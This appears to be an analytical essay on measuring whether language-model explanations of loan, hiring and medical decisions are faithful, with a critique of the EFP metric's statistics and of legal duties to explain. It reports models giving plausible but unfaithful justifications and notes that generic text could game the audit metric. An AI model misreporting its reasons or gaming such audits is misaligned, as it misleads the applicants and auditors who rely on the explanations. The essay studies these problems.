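# Black-box proxies for the faithfulness of language model explanations, and why they cannot tell grounded from generic text

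## Faithful, plausible and generic explanations

Organisations use large language models to help with decisions about loans, job applications and medical care, and the models can also write explanations of those decisions. A model can produce a fluent justification whether or not the reasons in it played any part in the decision, but readers tend to take it as an account of how the decision was made. Researchers and auditors have therefore looked for ways to measure how well explanations match the actual reasons for decisions. Some of these measures need no access to the model's internals. Veldanda (2026) introduced one of them, the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy (EFP), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, but conceded that it cannot tell explanations grounded in a decision from explanations that are equally uninformative for everyone.

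Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 9,000 euros, to be repaid over 48 months. She has held her job for two years and missed one credit-card payment last spring. The lender's language model rejects her application. The table shows four letters she might receive and, under each, what the model did in that version of the case.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | "You asked to repay over 48 months, which is too long for a loan of this size." The model would have approved the same application at 24 months. | "You missed a credit-card payment last spring." She did, but the model would have rejected her with a clean record too, because of the 48 months. |
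| **Generic** | "We are turning down all new applications this month." The lender had told the model to do exactly that, and nothing in her file mattered. | "We weighed your whole financial situation and it was not strong enough." The model did no such weighing. The 48 months settled it. |

The letter about the missed payment is probably the most dangerous of the four. She can confirm the missed payment from her bank statement, but it isn't why she lost the loan. She might spend a year repairing her record and then apply again for a 48-month loan.

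Language models sometimes write explanations that are specific and plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the experimenters swapped the two labels, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Both explanations are specific, but neither mentions the position of the option, which seems to explain the answers better than anything about football.

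The letter about turning everyone down, by contrast, is true but generic, since it would fit any other applicant equally well. A more personal letter would have been less faithful, because no detail in her file affected the decision. Being generic and being unfaithful are therefore different faults, and a test for one may miss the other. An auditor who marked down every generic letter would penalise this lender for honesty. The letter about the 48 months has neither fault. It is "grounded", meaning that it names the particular feature of the case that the decision depended on.

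Real letters don't fit the table so neatly. "Your application does not meet our criteria" is true of almost anyone a lender rejects. Its main fault is that it leaves out what mattered to the decision. The vaguer a letter is, the fewer claims it makes that could be false.

### Why faithfulness needs a proxy

The usual distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For a decision like the loan, an explanation is faithful if it reports what the decision depended on. All four letters could be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that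 the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

There is some reason to expect language models to produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. They learn from human writing, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this training favours explanations that sound like human reasoning but does not guarantee that they describe the model's own reasoning.

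Could a careful reader simply check? Jacovi and Goldberg think not, and their argument is short: someone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. For the same reason nobody can compile an answer key of correct explanations. Correct answers to the task itself are no substitute, since a model also has reasons for its wrong decisions. (The table above could say what the model did only because the model is fictional.)

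An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, the degree to which an explanation helps users reach their goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

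What researchers do instead is pick a property that faithful explanations ought to have, and test for that. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful.
- A model decides similar inputs similarly only if it reasons about them similarly. Explanations of similar decisions should then resemble each other, and explanations of dissimilar decisions should differ. EFP relies on something close to the second half of this.
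- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. A tester can then delete the words that an explanation singles out and see whether the decision changes.

They do not claim that all of these assumptions are true. They also note that the assumption about similar inputs is better for exposing unfaithful explanations than for certifying faithful ones, because certifying one would require checking an enormous number of inputs, perhaps all of them. A measure built on such an assumption is therefore a proxy. It tests whether an explanation has a property that faithful explanations should have, but an unfaithful explanation may have the same property for some other reason.

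Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it differs from that reasoning. They therefore call for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than judging it faithful or unfaithful.

In one kind of system, explanations can be checked against something close to a known answer. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, let a conventional statistical model make the decisions and used a language model only to write the letters. For each rejection they computed SHAP values, which score how much each feature of the applicant contributed to the prediction by averaging its effect over all possible combinations of features. Such scores, one for each part of the input,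 are called attributions. The language model received the applicant's details and the three top-scoring features and turned them into prose. According to one letter, the length of the loan had counted most against the application, at 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants.

Van den Bulck and colleagues had the scores, so they could check each letter against them, and they found that language models made plausible but false statements. This check covers only the step from scores to prose. If the scores themselves misdescribe the statistical model, a letter can match them perfectly and still mislead. When the language model makes the decision itself, there is no ready-made list of scores to check against.

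### Measuring from outside or from inside

One response is to use a white-box measure, which draws on the model's internals, such as attention weights, which govern how strongly the model draws on each word as it processes another, and gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with small changes to a given part of the input. A black-box measure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but it can still be sophisticated. Sun describes methods that delete, mask or replace words of the input and record how the output changes, and a tester can run many of these through repeated queries. White-box access doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because turning millions of internal numbers into a statement about reasons also requires assumptions.

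Auditors often have to use black-box measures. Agarwal and colleagues observe that gradient-based assessment is nearly impossible because language models are so large and often proprietary. A bank that rents a model over the internet only sends and receives text, and an auditor it hires sees no more than the bank does. Veldanda intends EFP for such situations, specifically third-party audits and conformity assessments, in which a system must be shown to meet legal requirements. Auditors can also apply a black-box measure in the same way to models from different companies.

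Comparing explanations also suits auditors, who already ask whether a system treats people alike. Veldanda opens with two job candidates who differ only in their names. Both receive rejection letters. One letter describes a gap in leadership experience and recommends reconsidering the candidate once the gap is closed, while the other says in a single sentence that the candidate does not appear to meet the requirements. An outside reader can see that the letters differ, but can't tell from reading them whether leadership experience had anything to do with the first rejection.

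### Legal duties to explain

Auditors also have a legal reason to care about these texts. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states that the reasons "must be specific". A lender cannot merely say that it acted on its "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter that cites only internal policy fails this requirement even if internal policy was the real reason.

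Accuracy is a separate requirement. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notes on sample forms in the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, in the copy on CustomsMobile, give an example of a specific reason that fails this requirement. If a lender considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies, it may not tick "insufficient credit references", even if that is the closest reason on the form. It has to write "insufficient bank references".

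The commentary even puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, although the applicant may not see how that relates to repaying a loan. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on record, for example, must also disclose that factor. But the reasons don't have to be very specific. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short or why it mattered.

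The commentary suggests finding the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of applicants who only just passed. This works for a scorecard because the lender can see the score for every factor. A language model that takes in a whole application as text doesn't provide these scores, and if the lender asks it for reasons, it generates more text.

In the European Union, the relevant right is in Article 86 of the AI Act. As Van den Bulck and colleagues set out, Annex III of the Act classes credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses. A person subject to a decision based on the output of such a system can demand a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has no equivalent of the American list of insufficient formulas, but it is hard to see how a letter that would fit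 any applicant could be meaningful, or how one with an invented reason could give the main elements of the decision.

Veldanda's May 2026 preprint cites Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, and gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, which was the date in the law at the time. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that fall under EU product-safety law.

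The Omnibus did not amend Article 86 itself. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the revised timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. On paper, the right to an explanation already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it seems unclear how much a rejected applicant can get from Article 86 before then.

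### Turning texts into numbers

An auditor with thousands of explanations to compare needs a number for how alike two texts are. A common way to get one starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program, the encoder, assigns to a text. The encoder's developers train it so that texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, *a* and *b*:

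$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths.

Real encoders typically use hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder places the letter about the 48 months at (3, 4), the letter about the missed payment at (4, 3), and the letter about turning everyone down at (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5, so the denominator for each pair is 25. For the first two letters, the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the first and third letters, the numerator is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so the cosine is 0, a right angle. Moving the first letter from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave both cosines unchanged, because the cosine does not depend on the vectors'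 lengths. Auditors who want a distance subtract the cosine from one, which gives 0.04 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

These coordinates are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The letter with the true reason and the letter with the false reason are very close together because both discuss one applicant's credit. The honest letter about turning everyone down is far from the honest letter about the 48 months. The formula takes two texts as input and has no term for the decision either text explains.

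## The Explanation Faithfulness Proxy and the study that introduced it

The formula for cosine similarity doesn't include the decision being explained, so a faithfulness measure based on it has to introduce the decision some other way. Veldanda does this through the prompts. He asks a model to justify one outcome for a person, asks the same model to justify the opposite outcome for the same person, and measures how much the two justifications differ. If an explanation depends on the decision, it should change when the decision changes.

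### One hiring case in four texts

Suppose Todd Harris applies to be a shift manager at a logistics company. He has worked on the warehouse floor for six years and has supervised two people. An auditor describes him to a model, says that the company rejected him, and asks the model to explain why. The auditor then sends the same description, but says that the company shortlisted him, and asks the model to explain that decision. This second explanation is the contrastive explanation, and the auditor uses it only for comparison.

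Next, the auditor changes only the name, from "Todd" to "Darnell", and repeats both prompts. The table shows what the model might write and the coordinates an encoder might assign to each text. The texts and coordinates are fictional.

| | Company rejected him | Company shortlisted him |
|---|---|---|
| **Todd** | "The role means leading a team of twelve, and Todd has only supervised two people." (3, 4) | "Todd has six years on the warehouse floor and knows how the shifts run." (5, 0) |
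| **Darnell** | "Darnell's profile is not a strong match for this role." (4, 3) | "Darnell's profile is a strong match for this role." (3, 4) |

For each man, the auditor computes an EFP level:

$$\text{EFP} = 1 - \cos(\text{embed}(e_d), \text{embed}(e_{\neg d}))$$

Here $e_d$ is the explanation of the stated decision, $e_{\neg d}$ is the contrastive explanation, and "embed" is the encoder. All four vectors have length 5, so the denominator of each cosine is 25. For Todd, the cosine is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0)/25 = 0.6, which gives a level of 0.4. For Darnell, it is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.96, which gives a level of 0.04. The EFP disparity is 0.36, the absolute difference between the two levels.

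In this case the score reflects a real difference. Todd's two texts cite different parts of his record, while Darnell's differ by a single word and mention nothing he has done.

But the disparity compares how far each rejection is from its own contrastive explanation, not how far the two rejections are from each other. Suppose the model had sent Darnell the same rejection as Todd, at (3, 4), and had justified shortlisting him with a text at (4, 3). Darnell's level would still be 0.04 and the disparity would still be 0.36, even though the two rejections were identical. Conversely, two very different rejections can have a disparity of zero if they are equally far from their own contrastive explanations.

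### The benchmark

Veldanda ran this procedure on 80 prompt templates, 20 in each of four domains: hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. For example, a hiring prompt might state that someone was rejected or shortlisted, and a medical prompt might state that someone was given standard or urgent care. He adapted the templates from BBQ, WinoBias and HolisticBias, three collections that researchers use to detect social bias in language models. The two people differ in race in 29 templates, in gender in 21, in age in 15, in religion in 8, and in a combination of attributes in the other 7.

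Veldanda gave each template to five models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. This produced 400 prompt pairs and 1,600 texts, counting a contrastive explanation for every explanation. API errors left four contrastive explanations missing, two from Qwen3 and two from GPT-OSS, so the EFP results cover 396 pairs. He capped each answer at 512 tokens and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. Every prompt specified the decision, so the models justified outcomes they had not chosen.

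EFP is one of eight metrics in the study. The others measure word count, the number of distinct reasons, sentiment, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary and the density of technical terms. Only EFP uses the contrastive explanations.

Changing a name is a standard method in audits of this kind, but a name carries several signals. Veldanda mentions cultural background, perceived socioeconomic status and how often the name occurs in training data. He therefore attributes the disparities to the combined signal and does not claim to have isolated race or gender.

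Keeping everything else constant also hides some disparities. Van den Bulck and colleagues found one when they checked letters against SHAP values in a dataset of employees of Saudi companies. In the statistical model, one to five years of work experience always counted as favourable. GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience. As a result, only 37% of women's letters gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men's.

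The error also affected younger employees more than older ones. When the experimenters relabelled the younger employees as older, accuracy hardly changed, from 34% to 32%. An audit that changes only the name or the age would probably have missed this problem, because both versions of an applicant would have received the same false explanation.

### The baseline results

Across the 396 pairs, Veldanda found a mean EFP disparity of 0.126 and a median of 0.041. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of pairs had very large disparities. Half of the pairs had a disparity of 0.041 or less, so the other half must average at least 0.21. In a typical pair, the two people's levels were nearly the same, and a pair like Todd and Darnell, at 0.36, would be unusual.

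Much of the disparity comes from GPT-OSS, which averaged 0.344 before any attempt to reduce it, compared with 0.128 for Qwen3. If these averages cover the same pairs as the overall mean, the other three models averaged about 0.05, and GPT-OSS would account for more than half of the total disparity with a fifth of the pairs. The overall mean understates the disparity for GPT-OSS and overstates it for the three lowest-scoring models.

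GPT-OSS on legal cases had the highest average of any model and domain, at 0.503. This figure comes from only 20 pairs, but the model's average across the other three domains works out to about 0.29, still far above the overall mean.

Veldanda interprets the legal result as a sign that GPT-OSS's explanations of opposite decisions are more alike for certain demographic groups than for others. The absolute difference can't support this by itself, because it doesn't show which group had the higher EFP. If the minority defendant had the higher EFP in ten pairs and the lower EFP in the other ten, the mean absolute difference could still be 0.503. Veldanda reports signed differences for five of the other metrics but not for EFP, so readers can't tell which group's explanations changed more with the decision.

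He also gives no examples of the texts behind the extreme scores, and some possible causes have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3, for instance, sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other, and encoders can place very short texts far from normal ones. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) found in *LExT* that an empty answer had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to an expert's sentence about morphine. They thought this was too high for a blank, but as an EFP level it would be 0.69, which is very large. Other encoders would give other numbers, but one blank among the four texts could be enough to make a pair look extremely unequal.

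Veldanda also reports a Cohen's *d* of 0.573 for EFP, a medium effect by convention. Veldanda divides the mean disparity by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation must be about 0.22. This *d* is hard to interpret because the disparities are absolute differences, which can't be negative. If two people's levels differed only by normally distributed noise, the absolute differences would have a *d* of about 1.3. EFP's *d* is lower because the extreme pairs inflate the standard deviation more than the mean. A medium effect is therefore no evidence that the models treated any group differently, and the mean and median are more useful.

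### What Veldanda claims and what he leaves out

Veldanda presents EFP as a heuristic for how much explanations vary with the decision, and he calls its results "exploratory signals warranting human evaluation". He treats the disparities in style as the study's main finding and EFP as a supplementary signal, not a validated measure of faithfulness. Besides the problem of generic explanations, he warns that the symmetry of the prompts, the behaviour of the embeddings and differences in style could affect the score. He applies the same caution to a follow-up experiment in which extra instructions lowered the disparities. He left factual correctness out of his framework because testing it would have required correct answers or expert annotation.

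He is bolder in his advice to practitioners, recommending automated audits with the metrics he introduces as a standard step in any deployment, at launch and afterwards. EFP is one of those metrics, but it is an exploratory signal, which seems a weak basis for routine compliance checks.

The paper also omits details that an auditor would need to repeat the EFP measurements. Veldanda names an encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, only for the metric that counts distinct reasons. He may have used the same one for EFP, but the formula just has "embed", and another encoder could produce different numbers. The paper doesn't give the wording of the contrastive prompts either. The templates and code are in a repository that he anonymised for peer review.

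The most important omission is probably the EFP levels, which would show whether the explanations changed with the decision at all. A disparity of 0.04 could be the difference between levels of 0.02 and 0.06, or between 0.70 and 0.74. The published figures give only a lower limit, and only in some cases. For example, the higher of the two levels in GPT-OSS's legal pairs must average at least 0.503, because a level cannot be negative.

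The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. No human readers rated the explanations. There appears to be no revised version and no published reply. The closest later work is the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, who do not cite the preprint.

### Other measures that compare texts

Researchers had compared model-written texts numerically before EFP, but they chose different texts to compare. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, compare a model's step-by-step reasoning with the problem it had to solve. For each step $h_i$, they find the most similar sentence $s_j$ in the problem statement and rescale the cosine so that it runs from 0 to 1:

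$$\text{r-align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The average over all steps is the Faithfulness-Step score. If a model writes two steps whose best matches have cosines of 0.8 and 0.4, the steps score 0.9 and 0.7, and the average is 0.8. "Faithfulness" here means fidelity to the problem statement rather than to the model's reasons. Todd's rejection would probably score higher than Darnell's, because the application mentions the two people he supervised. But the unfaithful loan letter about the missed payment would also score well, since the payment was in the applicant's file.

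Other scores in ROSCOE compare the steps with each other to find repetition, or with a reference solution to find missing steps. Golovneva and colleagues also use a separate model to detect contradictions, which embeddings can easily miss.

Another group of measures tests whether a model gives consistent answers when a tester rewords the question. The expectation is the reverse of EFP's: the prompts mean the same thing, so the answers should too. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, take the answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to *n* versions of a question and average their agreement over all pairs:

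$$\text{Cons}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

The function *f* can be a similarity score based on embeddings, or a model's estimate of whether one answer entails the other (if the first is true, the second must be). Raj and colleagues tried several options on 3,962 paraphrases of 817 questions. They also asked three volunteers whether the answers in each of 903 pairs meant the same thing. The entailment score correlated at 0.70 with the volunteers' judgements, compared with 0.54 for the embedding-based score.

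Their explanation is that two answers can be similar and still inconsistent. This could matter for EFP. Darnell's two texts, for example, make opposite claims in almost the same words, so an embedding may place them close together, whereas a model trained to detect contradictions would probably tell them apart. EFP has had no comparable test against human judgement.

Paraphrases could also have provided a useful control, but Veldanda did not test how much EFP changes when the person stays the same and only the wording of the prompt changes. Without knowing that, it is hard to say how much of a typical disparity is due to the name. In an experiment with 42 models, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of it. Rewording alone therefore lowered the similarity by 0.04, about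 the size of the median EFP disparity. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, the encoders may differ, and a change in average similarity is not the same quantity as a disparity.

Such a control would need paraphrases that mean the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a language model to check that each paraphrase asks for exactly the same information. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 of the pairs, with 92–98% agreement across datasets. An EFP audit could use a similar check to confirm that the contrastive prompt reverses the decision and changes nothing else.

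Paraphrase consistency can also reward generic text, because a model that gave the same vague answer every time would score very well. Shailya and colleagues tested six models on medical questions for which experts had written reference explanations. They reworded each prompt three times and measured how much the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and the reference varied. They combined this measure with a similar one from repeating the prompt, and all six models scored above 0.96 out of 1. Shailya and colleagues comment that the models could be equally effective or equally flawed.

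The same framework includes a test called counterfactual stability, which reverses the explanation and checks whether the decision changes, whereas EFP reverses the decision and measures how much the explanation changes. A larger model rewrites an explanation so that it supports the opposite answer, and the original model receives the question again with the rewritten explanation. The score is +1 if the model switches its answer, 0 if it gives no meaningful response and −1 if it keeps its answer. A switched answer is easier to interpret than a distance between two texts. However, a high score might only show that the model follows any explanation it receives, including one that had nothing to do with its original answer.

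## Why one score fits both grounded and generic explanations

Veldanda concedes that a low EFP disparity is consistent with both grounded and generic explanations but does not work through the reasons. The derivation below is therefore not his, and its examples use invented numbers.

### The same gap at different levels

Suppose an auditor tests two hiring models on Todd and Darnell. The first model writes grounded explanations, citing a candidate's six years on the warehouse floor to justify shortlisting him and the small number of people he supervised to justify rejecting him. The second writes only that the candidate is "a strong match" or "not a strong match". Todd's level is 0.42 and Darnell's is 0.40 with the first model, and their levels are 0.05 and 0.03 with the second, so both models have a disparity of 0.02.

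An auditor who has only the disparity between the two levels cannot recover the levels themselves, even with more data. Ten thousand pairs at 0.42 and 0.40 would produce the same disparities as ten thousand pairs at 0.05 and 0.03. Statisticians would say that EFP disparity leaves whether explanations are grounded or generic "not identified", because both cases can produce identical disparities, however many pairs the auditor collects.

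Generic text also has an advantage. Levels are never negative, and the gap between two non-negative numbers cannot exceed the larger one:

$$|a - b| \le \max(a, b)$$

If every level is below 0.05, every disparity must also be below 0.05. A developer who wanted to pass an audit could therefore train a model to write almost the same text for both decisions. A model whose explanations change a lot with the decision could have a high disparity, for example if its levels were 0.60 for one person and 0.20 for another. To get a low disparity, it has to change its explanations by similar amounts for both people.

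A low score can be evidence that a model's explanations are generic. Suppose an auditor tests 20 models, of which ten write grounded explanations and ten write generic ones with levels below 0.05. All ten generic models will pass, because their disparities will also be below 0.05. If four of the grounded models pass too, ten of the 14 passing models are generic. A model that passes is then probably generic, although the odds were even before the test.

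Philosophers call this way of achieving equality "levelling down", which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses. It closes a gap by taking something from the better-off group without giving anything to the worse-off group. If Todd used to receive a useful explanation and Darnell a useless one, giving both the useless one removes the disparity without helping Darnell, and Todd no longer knows what to work on.

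### What the levels would add

Publishing the levels would solve part of the problem, and Van den Bulck and colleagues publish the equivalent figures for their accuracy measures. They found that when nothing in a student's details seemed to support an adverse decision, some language models invented a reason. Students in poor health were in this position more often than other students (44% compared with 25%), so their letters contained more errors. One large Mistral model was 83% accurate for students in poor health and 92% for the rest, while a smaller model from the same company was 56% and 75% accurate. The smaller model has a wider gap and is also less accurate for both groups, which the gap alone would not show.

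GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none of the disparities that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, mainly because they handled the difficult cases correctly for everyone. A model that got every letter wrong would also have had no disparities, but its accuracy figures would clearly distinguish it from these two.

Accuracy, though, has a natural scale, on which 100% is the best possible result. An EFP level only measures the distance between two texts, and no particular distance is the right one. Suppose two lenders base their decisions solely on an applicant's debt ratio, the share of income that goes to repaying debts. Maria's ratio is 41%. Only one of the lenders' models ever cites this figure.

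| | Text for a refusal | Text for an approval | EFP level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Your debt repayments take up 41% of your income, which is too much for this loan." (3, 4) | "Your debt repayments take up 41% of your income, which is acceptable for this loan." (4, 3) | 0.04 |
| **Generic** | "We regret that your application falls outside our lending criteria." (3, 4) | "Congratulations, and welcome to the bank!" (5, 0) | 0.40 |

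The levels follow from the invented coordinates, as Todd's and Darnell's did. The grounded texts are close together because the debt ratio is the right thing to cite for either outcome. The generic texts are far apart because banks use different stock phrases for good and bad news. A real encoder might give other distances, but the formula allows this ordering.

No cut-off would pass the grounded lender and fail the generic one. If the auditor requires a level of at least 0.2, the generic lender passes and the grounded one fails. Both pass if the cut-off is below 0.04, and both fail if it is above 0.40. Treating low levels as good would get Maria's case right, but it would also give a good rating to the hiring model that writes "a strong match" or "not a strong match" for everybody.

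A level close to zero shows that the text hardly changed with the decision, but the text may still be faithful. The honest letter about turning down all new applications is an example. In a month when that lender approved everyone, it could truthfully send the same letter with "approving" in place of "turning down". Specific reasons can produce a high level even when they are false. A model's explanations might attribute a refusal to a missed credit-card payment and an approval to two years in the same job, when the length of the loan decided both.

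So an auditor could use levels to see how much a model's wording depends on the decision it has to justify. This would be useful, especially when a disparity suddenly falls, but it would not show whether either text gives the real reason.

### The mitigation experiment

The ambiguity matters most in an experiment where Veldanda tried to reduce the disparities. He chose the two models with the highest disparities overall, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B, and ran all 80 templates with each of two prefixes before the prompt. In the "blind" prefix, he told the model to ignore all personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. In the "fairness" prefix, he told it to write equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's demographic background.

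Mean EFP disparity fell sharply in all four combinations:

| | No prefix | Blind | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 0.344 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

These are reductions of 78% to 95%. The other three models probably averaged about 0.05 without any prefix, so adding one instruction seems to have given the two worst models better scores than those three.

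Veldanda compared the disparities with and without each prefix using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be larger than values in another. He reports effect sizes between 0.59 and 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that every value in one set exceeds every value in the other. This means that a random pair from the original results would have a larger disparity than a random pair from the results with a prefix about 80% to 84% of the time.

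The prefixes had few other effects. Veldanda made 32 comparisons, covering eight metrics, two models and two prefixes, and found six significant reductions. Four were the EFP results, and the other two were in the number of distinct reasons GPT-OSS gave. The average gap between two people fell from 4.2 reasons to about 3.2 with the blind prefix and 3.1 with the fairness prefix. Gaps in length, sentiment, hedging, reading level, vocabulary and technical terms did not fall significantly in either model. Qwen3's average gap in length rose from 74 words to 101 with the blind prefix, but not significantly.

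Veldanda offers two readings of the fall in EFP disparity. The explanations may have become more consistently sensitive to the decision across groups, or they may have become uniformly generic. He calls the two "observationally equivalent under EFP" and says people would have to evaluate the explanations before anyone could conclude that the prefixes improved them.

His other metrics offer a little evidence against the simplest version of the generic reading, in which Qwen3 had begun to give everyone the same two lines of boilerplate. If it had, the gap in length should have shrunk, and a gap of 101 words would be unlikely. But a model can be vague at any length, so this doesn't rule out other generic explanations.

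Publishing the levels would have helped considerably. Suppose GPT-OSS's average levels without a prefix were 0.50 for the first person in each pair and 0.16 for the second, a gap close to the reported one. If the blind prefix had changed them to 0.45 and 0.43, the second person's explanations, which had hardly responded to the decision, would now respond to it. If it had changed them to 0.04 and 0.02, the explanations would have stopped responding for both people. The published disparity would be about 0.02 in either case. Veldanda must have computed the levels to get the disparities, so publishing them would have required no new queries.

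Maria's example shows why someone would have to read the texts even with the levels. A fall to 0.04 and 0.02 might mean that GPT-OSS's explanations had become vague, or that they had begun to cite the same decisive fact for both outcomes. The prefixes might also have just prevented refusals or cut-off answers, which can produce very large disparities on their own.

It is also unclear which texts Veldanda compared, because he doesn't say whether he collected new contrastive explanations with the prefixes in place. He counts 320 "mitigated explanations", the product of 80 templates, two models and two prefixes. But each template involves two people, so there should be 640 explanations, or 1,280 if he also collected new contrastive ones. The figure of 320 probably counts pairs of people, and if so, it doesn't show whether he collected them.

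The meaning of the result depends on whether Veldanda reused the old contrastive explanations. If he did, each new level compares a text written with the prefix to one written without it, so the level would include the prefix's effect on the model's style as well as the effect of the decision. Any faulty contrastive texts would also have stayed in the data, and a faulty text for only one of the two people would tend to keep their disparity high. Since the disparities nearly vanished, either he collected new contrastive texts or the old ones were not the main source of the extreme scores.

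Veldanda did not try a prefix unrelated to fairness, such as an instruction to use British spelling, though this would have been easy to add. If that prefix had also cut GPT-OSS's disparity from 0.344 to about 0.02, the content of the two fairness instructions could hardly explain their effect.

### A test that could not fail

Before trying to reduce the disparities, Veldanda tested whether they existed and reports that they were statistically significant on all eight metrics, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁶². A *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if there were no effect. The test would have produced values this small for almost any set of texts, so they are not the overwhelming evidence they appear to be. There appears to be no published critique of this step, so the argument here is derived from the definition of the test, and readers can check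 it by hand.

Veldanda used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test from SciPy, a scientific software library. The test checks whether a list of differences is symmetric about zero. It discards any differences that are zero, ranks the rest by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For differences of 0.10, −0.06 and 0.03, the ranks are 3, 2 and 1, and the positive ones add up to 4 out of a possible 6. If the differences were symmetric about zero, the positive ranks would add up to about half the total on average.

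But Veldanda gave the test absolute differences. These can't be negative, so the three numbers become 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, and the positive ranks add up to 6 out of 6. Absolute differences always give the largest possible sum, which is why the test found a disparity.

The smallest *p*-value that it can return for 400 differences follows from the number of pairs alone. The sum of the ranks from 1 to 400 is

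$$T = \frac{400 \times 401}{2} = 80{,}200$$

If the differences were symmetric about zero, the expected sum would be half of that, 40,100, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{400 \times 401 \times 801}{24}} \approx 2{,}313.7$$

The result is therefore (80,200 − 40,100)/2,313.7 ≈ 17.33 standard deviations above the expected value. On a normal curve, the probability of a value at least that high is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. (The exact probability is that of tossing 400 heads in a row, about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, but SciPy by default uses the normal curve for samples this large.)

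Veldanda reports a *p*-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four metrics: sentiment, reading level, variety of vocabulary and EFP. This is twice the minimum because he corrected for running several tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. With eight tests and four tied for the smallest value, the multiplier is 8/4 = 2. The published figures match what the test would return for 400 pairs of texts that differed by any amount.

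The match is too good for EFP. Its results are supposed to cover only the 396 complete pairs, but the smallest possible *p*-value for 396 pairs without ties is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁶⁷ before correction, and he reports a lower one after correction. The four incomplete pairs may have stayed in the test by mistake, or the table may contain an error. This makes no practical difference to the evidence, since neither number provides information about demographic groups.

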